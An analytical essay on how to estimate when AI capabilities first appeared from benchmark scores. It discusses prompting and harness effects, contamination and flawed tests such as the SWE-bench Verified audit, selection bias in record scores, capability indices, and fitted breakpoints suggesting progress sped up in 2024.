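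ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and uses the Standard one to compare developers. It argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games even with a minimal interface. But if an onset date is meant to reflect what anyone could have done with the model, the best reasonable harness is the better choice. Testers then need to put similar effort into harnesses for the older models, or they will mistake better harnesses for better models.

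### Step-by-step prompting

People sometimes use a model before researchers discover one of its abilities. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 to solve arithmetic word problems. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the MultiArith problem set and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

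Under a 50% criterion, that version of GPT-3 failed MultiArith with the ordinary prompt and passed with the longer one, without being retrained. Writing out the steps let it use intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to skip. Discovering this moved the onset date back to that version's release. Any onset date can move back if someone finds a better prompt for an old model.

Developers have since trained many models to reason before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. If GPT-3 and a recent model are given the same plain question, the recent model will write out its steps and GPT-3 may not, so the test is equal only in that the prompt is the same. A fairer re-run would try the same short list of prompts on both models and use the one that works best for each.

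A tester has to choose the prompt using practice tasks that are separate from the test tasks. Suppose a model can solve 45% of tasks whatever the prompt, and a tester tries ten prompts on 100 test tasks each. Each prompt would have about an 18% chance of scoring 50 or more by luck. If the ten results were independent, at least one would score that high 87% of the time. A tester who reported only the best prompt would then usually date the ability too early.

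### Training on the test task

Developers know which benchmarks matter and can prepare models for a type of question without showing them the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers do not regard this as cheating, but it makes comparisons between older and newer models misleading.

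They tested 56 base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions, on the MMLU knowledge test and the GSM8K maths problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because around then developers began to describe this kind of preparation. To compare models with the same amount of training compute, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon,$$

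where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, $r$ is the chance level and $\epsilon$ is random error. The number $c_e$ marks the amount of compute (on a log scale) at which scores start to rise, and $\alpha$ is the slope after that point. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

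The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. Newer models had apparently already received much of this preparation.

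As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of older models and compared them with the originals. The difference was much like the one between old and new models, and giving both groups further training removed it. The apparent progress in accuracy per unit of compute since November 2023 also shrank to about a sixth of its original size. These comparisons hold compute fixed, so they are consistent with the best models having improved, since frontier developers were also using more compute. The study included no models above 70 billion parameters.

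Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about $10^{22}$ FLOPs of training compute. After the models were trained on 64,000 task examples, scores began to rise at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, roughly a seventeenth as much, and compute explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. The scoring rule had not changed, so differences in task preparation explain part of the jump. When the researchers scored the models without this training using the continuous Brier score, a finer metric, the sharp rise on MMLU remained.

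### Does the correction uncover an ability or teach it?

Training an old model on 600,000 maths examples can teach it some maths. If the model passes GSM8K only after that training, the pass does not show that it had the ability when it was released. Using such training to correct the date may therefore replace one error with another, by crediting a 2022 model with something it learned from researchers in 2024.

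There is good evidence that older models already had much of the knowledge MMLU tests, and that newer models mainly gained skill with multiple-choice tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers as continuations of the question. With this format and no extra training, newer models had no significant advantage. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), newer models had no significant advantage on the original versions, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options.

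Dating a capability from MMLU's lettered questions may give a date that is too late for when models gained the knowledge, and too early for when they gained broader understanding, if readers take the score as a sign of that. GSM8K has no lettered options, so it can't be checked by removing them. The maths training may have taught older models how to present a solution, how to solve the problems, or both. Testing models during fine-tuning could help separate these explanations, because a large improvement after a few hundred examples would be better evidence of an existing ability than one that takes hundreds of thousands.

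The corrected score is still useful because anyone can fine-tune a model with downloadable weights. The date when such a model could do a dangerous task after modest training may matter more than the date when it could do the task without it. A researcher who reports the corrected date should say how much training the model received. The method requires suitable training data and access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, which rules out many withdrawn and private models.

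### The SWE-bench Verified audit

If a test's answers have leaked, a model can pass by remembering them instead of solving the problems. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real problems from 12 public Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the new code fixes the fault without breaking anything else. The original fixes are public, so a model may have read them during training.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company would stop using the benchmark. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, according to OpenAI, and at least 59.4% of the problems had flawed tests that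 rejected working solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no ordinary correct solution could pass them, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result. An onset criterion of 85% would then be impossible to meet by writing good code alone. A model could meet it only by guessing or remembering details that the tests demand but the problem description leaves out. (The auditors chose problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set.)

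OpenAI also found evidence of leaks, as every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fixes or other specific details for at least some of the problems. A flawed test delays the onset date, while a remembered fix brings it forward. The six-point rise in the best score amounts to 30 problems, and the score alone doesn't show how many of those the newer models solved by skill.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. This may be another reason for the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro in the token-budget study. The six models averaged 67.3% with one long attempt and 70.1% with ten short ones, close to the limit of roughly 70% that would apply if 30% of the tasks were broken. The study used only 100 of the tasks, so its share of broken tasks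 may differ.

A benchmark's harness can also change over time. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and reports a major upgrade to its testing software in February 2026. Scores from before and after the upgrade appear under the same benchmark name but are not directly comparable.

### Checking AIME 2025 for leaked answers

Researchers who can't inspect the training data can look for scores that are suspiciously high compared with those on a related test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* did this for the 2025 AIME competition. Its problems became public on 6 February 2025, so models released before then could not have trained on the published problems. The comparison test was MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems that predates every model in the analysis.

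The researchers fitted

$$\operatorname{logit}(y) = \alpha + \beta\operatorname{logit}(m) + \gamma D + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is a model's AIME score, $m$ is its MATH-500 score, and $D$ is 1 if the model came out after the AIME problems did. The logit of a score $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If leaked problems raised the AIME scores of later models, $\gamma$ should be positive. A value of 0.5, for example, would raise an expected score of 50% to 62%.

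Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, the estimated inflation in AIME scores was positive, but its p-value was 0.15. The researchers found no clear sign of inflation, though they could not rule out a modest amount. Even a statistically significant result would have been ambiguous, because newer training methods may improve scores on hard competition problems more than on easier ones. The check would also miss leaks if newer models had trained on the answers to both tests, because their MATH-500 scores would rise too and their AIME scores would look normal.

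For a single onset date, knowing whether the model or the test came first can be more informative than a regression. A model that finished training before anyone published the test cannot have passed by reading the published answers. If the first model to pass came out after the test, researchers can write new problems of the same difficulty and see whether it still passes.

### How each condition moves the date

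"Earlier" and "later" compare the estimated onset with the one that a fair and well-run test would give.

| Condition | Effect on the estimated onset |
|---|---|
| Token budget too small | Later |
| Harness discards reasoning or earlier moves | Later |
| Old models need a step-by-step prompt and don't get one | Later |
| Tester picks the best prompt using the test itself | Earlier |
| Many submissions, with credit if any is correct | Earlier, especially with feedback |
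| Only newer models have practised the test format | Later for the underlying knowledge, with a larger jump; earlier if the score stands for a broader ability |
| Every model gets the same extra task training | Earlier, possibly too early if the training teaches the ability |
| Answers leaked into the training data | Earlier |
| Tests reject correct solutions | Later, or never |

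## Reading the frontier from published scores

Leaderboards, system cards and papers already contain thousands of scores for models with known release dates, so a researcher can estimate the frontier without running any models. But the scores come from many testers who used different methods, and hardly any of those testers chose their models in order to date a capability.

### Records set by luck

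The running maximum rises even when models do not improve. Suppose ten models, released one after another, can each solve 40% of a large pool of tasks. Each attempts 100 tasks from the pool, with results like these:

| Release | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 41 | 38 | 45 | 36 | 43 | 40 | 34 | 39 | 48 | 42 |
| Running maximum | 41 | 41 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 48 | 48 |

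If ten equally able models are tested in turn, the third and ninth might set new records by chance, making the frontier appear to advance by seven points. Two new records is about the average for ten such models. Ignoring ties, the second model has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on, which gives an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 1.9, new records after the first. The apparent advance remains because later low scores don't lower the record.

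The record also depends on how many models people test.

| Equally able models tested | Expected highest score | Chance that at least one scores 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3% |
| 10 | 48 | 24% |
| 20 | 49 | 42% |
| 50 | 51 | 75% |
| 100 | 52 | 94% |

If the onset criterion is a score of 50, some model will probably meet it in a year with 50 releases, but probably not in a year with ten, even though no model in either year can really solve more than 40% of the tasks.

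Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, give an approximate formula for the effect. If $L$ equally able models have a true score of $\mu$, and luck moves the score on a single run by a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the highest average over $G$ runs is expected to be

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}}.$$

With 20 models and one run each, the formula gives a bias of 12 points in the example, but the true figure is about 9. The formula is more useful for showing what the bias depends on. The bias grows slowly with the number of models, and averaging four independent runs halves it. Fowler and colleagues studied a different kind of frontier, the score from picking the best of 21 models separately for each question. With ten runs per model, the bias inflated that score by up to 8.7%.

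A researcher who can run only one new test should therefore retest the record-holder. The new result would not have been selected for being high, so its expected value in this example is 40.

### One benchmark name, several tests

A list of records can also mix scores from tests run in different ways. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) tracks SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In its fitted trend, the odds of solving a problem grew about 5.8-fold per year. But the April 2026 score, 85.1% for GPT-5.5, is OpenAI's own figure, while the July scores come from an independent harness. The paper labels the two kinds of score but fits one line through both, so part of the 12-point rise between April and July may come from the change of tester.

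The choice of source can change the onset date too. In Kaliaperumal's table of milestones, the first score above 80% is GPT-5.5's in April 2026, but according to OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, a model had passed 80% by February. The July scores are also far above the 83.6% ceiling that the audit suggested. Repaired tests or leaked answers could explain the gap.

### The 98th percentile instead of the maximum

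*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates a high percentile of scores instead of the maximum. Its "capability boundary" is the score that 98% of models built with a given amount of training compute do not exceed. The researchers used about 5,000 existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and tested about 2,000 more models. Many of these are different tunings of the same base model, and the compute figure covers only the base model's pre-training.

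In the example of equally able models, the 98th percentile is a score of 50, which is still 10 points too high because luck raises the percentile too. But the percentile stays at 50 however many models people test, while the expected maximum would rise to about 59 with 10,000 models.

A percentile is also less sensitive to a single strange result. One model with a billion parameters, whose name includes "Benchmaxx", scored 48% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The next best model with the same base scored 8%. The researchers did not establish why, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement in training, whereas an isolated high score may come from leaked answers or tuning to the benchmark.

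The boundary is an S-shaped curve,

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z),$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The curve starts at a floor of $y_0$ and levels off at $y_0 + L$, while $a$ and $\beta$ set where it rises and how steeply.

An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores. To place the curve near the top, the researchers used the pinball loss, which penalises the two directions of error differently. If a model's score is $r$ above the curve (or below it, when $r$ is negative), the loss is

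$$\rho(r) = \max\big(0.98\,r,\ -0.02\,r\big).$$

A model 10 points above the curve adds 0.098 to the total, and a model 10 points below it adds 0.002. One model above the curve therefore has as much influence on the fit as 49 below it, and these influences balance when 2% of models are above the curve. The researchers smoothed the corner at $r = 0$ to make fitting easier and added a small penalty to keep the parameters stable.

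At $10^{24}$ FLOPs of training compute, the estimated boundary ranges from 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

### Fitting one period and testing the next

To test whether the boundary moves, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, then three quarters ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and measured the share of models from the next period that were on or below it. The coverage error is that share minus the intended 98%. If 93 of 100 new models are on or below the curve, the error is −5 points, and seven models are above the curve instead of the intended two.

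The coverage error stayed within 2 points on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge), BBH (mixed reasoning problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). Newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than they should have on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, most clearly between the first two periods.

The 2 points refer to the share of models, so the result does not mean that scores were within 2 points of the curve. An error of −2 means that twice as many models as intended beat the boundary. The error can never exceed +2, even if the curve is far too high, because a curve cannot cover more than 100% of the models. The pinball loss does rise when a curve is too high, and it was also stable on the same four benchmarks.

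A stable boundary doesn't mean that the best models stopped improving. It means that models with the same compute reached about the same scores as before, so developers could still raise the frontier by training larger models. For a passing score of $s$, rearranging the curve gives the compute a developer would need:

$$z^{*} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{s-y_0}{y_0+L-s} - a\right].$$

Where the boundary is stable, the ability should appear when somebody first releases a well-tuned model trained with enough compute. In mathematics, $z^{*}$ fell over time, so the date the ability appeared also depended on when training methods improved.

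A second fit used model size in place of compute and included newer models. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. It also rose on MMLU-Pro, from 15% to 52%, where the compute-based boundary had been stable. This may be because developers trained later models of this size on more text, which takes more compute.

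### What the boundary leaves out

The sigmoid compute curve predicted the next period only moderately better than a flat line, which ignores compute. Its average coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the flat line. A more flexible curve did slightly worse than the sigmoid, at 2.4 points.

The comparison between periods also excluded new models whose compute was outside the range of the earlier ones, to avoid extrapolating. That is reasonable for testing the curve, but it can leave out the largest new models, which often set records. When the researchers later tested models missing from the leaderboard, including some released up to March 2026, the old boundaries still held on most benchmarks. The main exception was again mathematics, where the boundary had risen mostly among models with the most compute.

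The method relies on models with downloadable weights, which can trail the best private ones by months. It also needs an estimate of training compute, which developers of private models seldom publish. The researchers fitted private models where they could. Those models' scores on GPQA's hardest subset rose with compute much as open models' scores did, but their scores on MATH and on a mock version of the AIME competition showed no clear relationship with compute. The estimates also leave out compute used after pre-training, which can be substantial.

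The 98th percentile has another drawback for dating an onset. If only one model in a group of 100 gains an ability, that model is an outlier and the percentile hardly moves. The boundary rises only when several models have the ability, so it shows when the ability became achievable with good current methods. That will usually be later than when the first model gained it.

### Linking benchmarks that no single model has taken

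An old model may have scores only on tests that are now too easy, and a new one only on tests that did not exist when the old one came out. The Epoch Capabilities Index compares them through other models that took both kinds of test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

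$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose four invented models have taken two benchmarks, Easy and Hard.

| Invented model | Easy | Hard | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
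| P | 80% | not tested | 1.39 |
| Q | 88% | 20% | 1.99 |
| R | 92% | 50% | 2.44 |
| S | not tested | 60% | 2.57 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher sets Easy's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. P's capability is then $\ln(0.80/0.20)$, or 1.39, and the same calculation gives Q's and R's capabilities from their Easy scores. R scored 50% on Hard, so Hard's difficulty equals R's capability, 2.44. Between Q and R, the logit on Hard rises by 1.39 while capability rises by 0.45, which gives a slope of 3.08. S scored 60% on Hard, so its capability is $2.44 + \ln(0.60/0.40)/3.08$, or 2.57. P and S have no test in common, but the equation predicts that P would score about 4% on Hard and S about 93% on Easy.

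The link between the tests is only as reliable as the scores of the models that connect them. If R had scored 93% on Easy instead of 92%, S's estimated capability would have been 2.76. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rises by about 0.55 units per year, so that one-point difference would shift the estimate by about four months of progress. Their estimates use 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and they dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, takes the place of Easy in their fit. The published ECI rescales the results so that GPT-5 is at 150.

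Linking can date success on a test that the early models never took. Under a 50% criterion, the onset is the release date of the first model whose capability reaches the test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues list notable models with their capability scores, including GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28, o4-mini at 2.47 and o3 at 2.51. The estimated onset for a test as difficult as Hard would be April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini.

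These dates are least reliable for the hardest tests. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data provide little evidence of where scores will start to rise. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make the predicted onset too late. The equation assumes that scores can fall to zero, but WinoGrande offers two options per question. A model that guessed every answer would score 50%, the same as a model with a capability of 0.

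### Why one number can miss a capability

Ranking models on one scale assumes that those better at one thing are better at everything. This works well as a rough description. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, which they had not used to fit those scores. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while single benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62%.

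The errors, however, differ between developers. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. If the first model to pass a coding test is better at code than its score on the general index predicts, an onset date calculated from that index will be too late.

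In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that general benchmarks do not. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.

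Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. Under the rule Zhu had set in advance, one factor was enough, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

A second test had a different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically significant. It held for the linear models that predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors. Three factors also predicted the eight general benchmarks better, so a single number loses some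 of the information in both economic and general test scores.

Benchmark scores correlate partly because they all tend to rise with release date. Two unrelated skills that both improve every year will correlate strongly in a set of old and new models, even if one reached a useful level two years before the other. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so its true size is unclear.

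An index like the ECI is therefore better suited to dating broad progress, such as when models overtook GPT-4 overall, than to dating a particular skill. Combining many scores reduces the effect of luck in any one of them, but it also reduces the effect of a jump in one skill. If a developer trains a model intensively on network attacks and its score on a benchmark of that skill rises from 5% to 60%, the average of 12 benchmarks rises by less than five points. If none of the 12 tests network attacks, the average may not change. Zhu's study supports this only indirectly, because it tested groups of fairly broad benchmarks, not a single narrow skill.

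### Published claims that models cannot do something

Papers that report failures can also help date a capability. Unless the researchers tested the best models of the time, though, a March 2026 paper reporting that language models cannot do a task does not show that the ability had yet to appear.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They used a language model to extract the details, mostly from abstracts. For 12,668 of the papers, they could compare the ECI of the best model tested with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months apart, and their scores differ by 7.9 points, so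 at that pace the gap represents about a year of progress.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test dates, which most papers do not report. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication.

| Assumption about the test date | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| Day of publication, if not stated | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication, if not stated | 10.45 |
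| 365 days before publication, if not stated | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable ECI score | 3.52 |

The typical paper is behind the frontier under every assumption, but the headline figure of 10.45 is much less certain than its confidence interval (10.31 to 10.45) suggests. Papers that state a test date may differ from the rest in other ways. The gap widened by about 4 points with each year of publication. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026.

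Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Of the full texts they could examine, only 18.4% gave a test date. Of those that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on.

The models tested in papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the frontier than those in papers with positive ones. But the same lag weakens a negative result more, because an old model's success still shows that the ability existed, while its failure is little evidence about newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how many of the reported failures a frontier model would have avoided.

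A reader can still use a published failure as evidence about the model tested, in the set-up used. Suppose a paper from March 2026 tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, and the model failed without tools. Starting the onset interval at the publication date would put its start 20 months after the model's release. Even July 2024 would be too late, because the larger GPT-4o was already available and might have passed.

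## Testing for a break and predicting later releases

An onset date describes a single ability. Researchers also use record scores to test whether frontier models began improving faster overall at some date, because a lasting speed-up would make every later ability appear sooner. Several analyses find such a break in 2024 but differ on the month and the cause. Other researchers have tried to predict onset dates before the models are released.

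### Fitting a breakpoint

A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend changes its level or slope. The simplest version is a line that bends once:

$$y = a + bt + c\max(0,\ t-\tau),$$

where $y$ is the score, $t$ is the release date and $\tau$ is the breakpoint. The slope is $b$ before the breakpoint and $b+c$ after it. For any fixed $\tau$ this is an ordinary regression, so a computer can try thousands of dates and keep the one with the smallest squared errors.

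Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this method to the ECI. The data cover 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and 17 of them set a record. The best fit among 5,000 candidate dates was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting $c$ to zero gives the straight line back. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each fitted number. If the errors follow a bell curve, then up to a constant

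$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n,$$

where RSS is the sum of squared errors, $n$ is the number of points and $k$ is the number of fitted parameters. The lower value wins. With 17 points, each parameter costs $\ln 17$, or about 2.8. Epoch counts two parameters for the straight line and four for the bent one, so the bend has to lower the first term by more than 5.7. It lowered it by about 9.2, which corresponds to a 42% cut in squared error, and the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. A reader who had thought the two shapes equally likely should now favour the bend by 5.7 to 1.

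Those odds are moderate, and they probably overstate the evidence for a bend. The BIC treats the date as one ordinary parameter, but searching through 5,000 dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a bend. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples.

### A clear bend with an unclear date

The BIC compares a line that bends with a straight one, so it doesn't measure how much better a bend in April 2024 fits than one in a nearby month. With Epoch's slopes, moving the bend by three months shifts the later line by at most 1.8 points. That is small compared with the uncertainty interval for GPT-4o, a model from that spring, which runs from 117.9 to 130.6. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

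Analyses of METR's time horizons date the break differently. Epoch's method puts it in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. A separate analysis refitted METR's series thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024, with the 5th percentile at the start of 2023 and the 95th in mid-May 2024. The refits share most of their models, so this spread understates the uncertainty.

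In an online comment, Korenblit describes another fit that also allows for errors in METR's estimates of task length. It puts the break in early 2024, with a later slope more than seven times the earlier one. Korenblit's comparison gives the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

The shape of the curve is also an open choice. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried curves that speed up, stay straight or level off, and found that the data barely separate them, although forecasts depend heavily on which one a researcher picks. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve, whose growth slows after a midpoint, to the horizons of 15 frontier models and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential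 curve.

Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted the horizon in minutes and METR fitted its logarithm. In minutes, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon adds 144 to the squared error, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold adds less than 0.1. The S-curve could therefore fit the early models poorly without adding much to the total error. Ge and colleagues also tested it only on the models they had used to fit it.

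Later models soon exceeded the S-curve. The ceiling of such a curve is twice its height at the midpoint, so METR's original horizons of 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 that July put the ceiling near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the preprint, and even METR's lower estimate of its horizon, about 7 hours, is more than twice that ceiling. Ge and colleagues had offered the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, but the result shows that a close fit to past models can reveal little about the next one.

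### Predicting releases left out of the fit

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) evaluates curves by how well they predict results for models not used to fit them. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

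The study fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Equation |
|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | straight, or bent once if the BIC prefers it |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ |
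| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. The split curve has a separate starting level and rate of improvement for these models.

Epoch fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date and measured its errors on later models. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated this. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score was the typical error on releases in the six months after each cutoff, a period the researchers chose in advance.

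They also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by holding each record flat until it was beaten and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight lines keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

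On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, the reasoning split predicted best overall. Reasoning models began with a jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so the study doesn't establish a growth rate. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best. Its data cover only about a year of models before the reasoning era, which makes a break hard to detect. Epoch also suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools.

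The test excludes later scores but still relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, which nobody had released yet. The result is therefore better evidence that the two groups followed different trends than that anyone could have predicted the change.

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI lines with 10 record-setting non-reasoning models and 13 record-setting reasoning models. The non-reasoning models had advanced by 6 points a year and the reasoning models by 14. For simplicity, Epoch counted every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model. The reasoning line reaches 169.9 when extended to the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.3 for a new record-holder.

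### A break that seems to precede its cause

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, a break in April 2024 is five months too early. Even the late end of Epoch's interval, in August, is before the release of o1-preview.

Some of the mismatch arises because the fitted line can bend but cannot jump. On Epoch's updated figures, the non-reasoning line stood at 132.6 in mid-September 2024 and the reasoning line at 137.3, a jump of 4.7 points. A bent line has to start climbing before the jump to reach the higher level. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. If releases were spaced one to three months apart along these two lines from March 2023 to December 2025, the best-fitting bent line would turn upwards in April or May 2024, four or five months before the first reasoning model.

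But non-reasoning models also began improving faster that spring in the same figures. Their record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way, which could account for some of the contrast. Still, reasoning models can't explain the gains that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made before September. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on problems with checkable answers raised scores before models wrote out long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software tasks for its time, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

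Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a label for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more computing power used for each answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and written reasoning. Most of its evidence for acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up in abilities that are harder to check.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the distance between two ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, so a steeper line need not mean that models gained ability faster. It also argues that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure. The ECI and METR's horizons could both show a break in 2024 because they share a distortion, in which case their agreement would add little evidence that the break is real.

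The speed-up could also be real but temporary. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that developers have been scaling up costly methods from a very low starting point. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total cost, and the next tenfold increase adds 83%. Gains that depend on such increases would slow once further increases became too expensive, although Epoch's reasoning line showed steady growth up to its last record in June 2026.

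### Six routes from the past to a score

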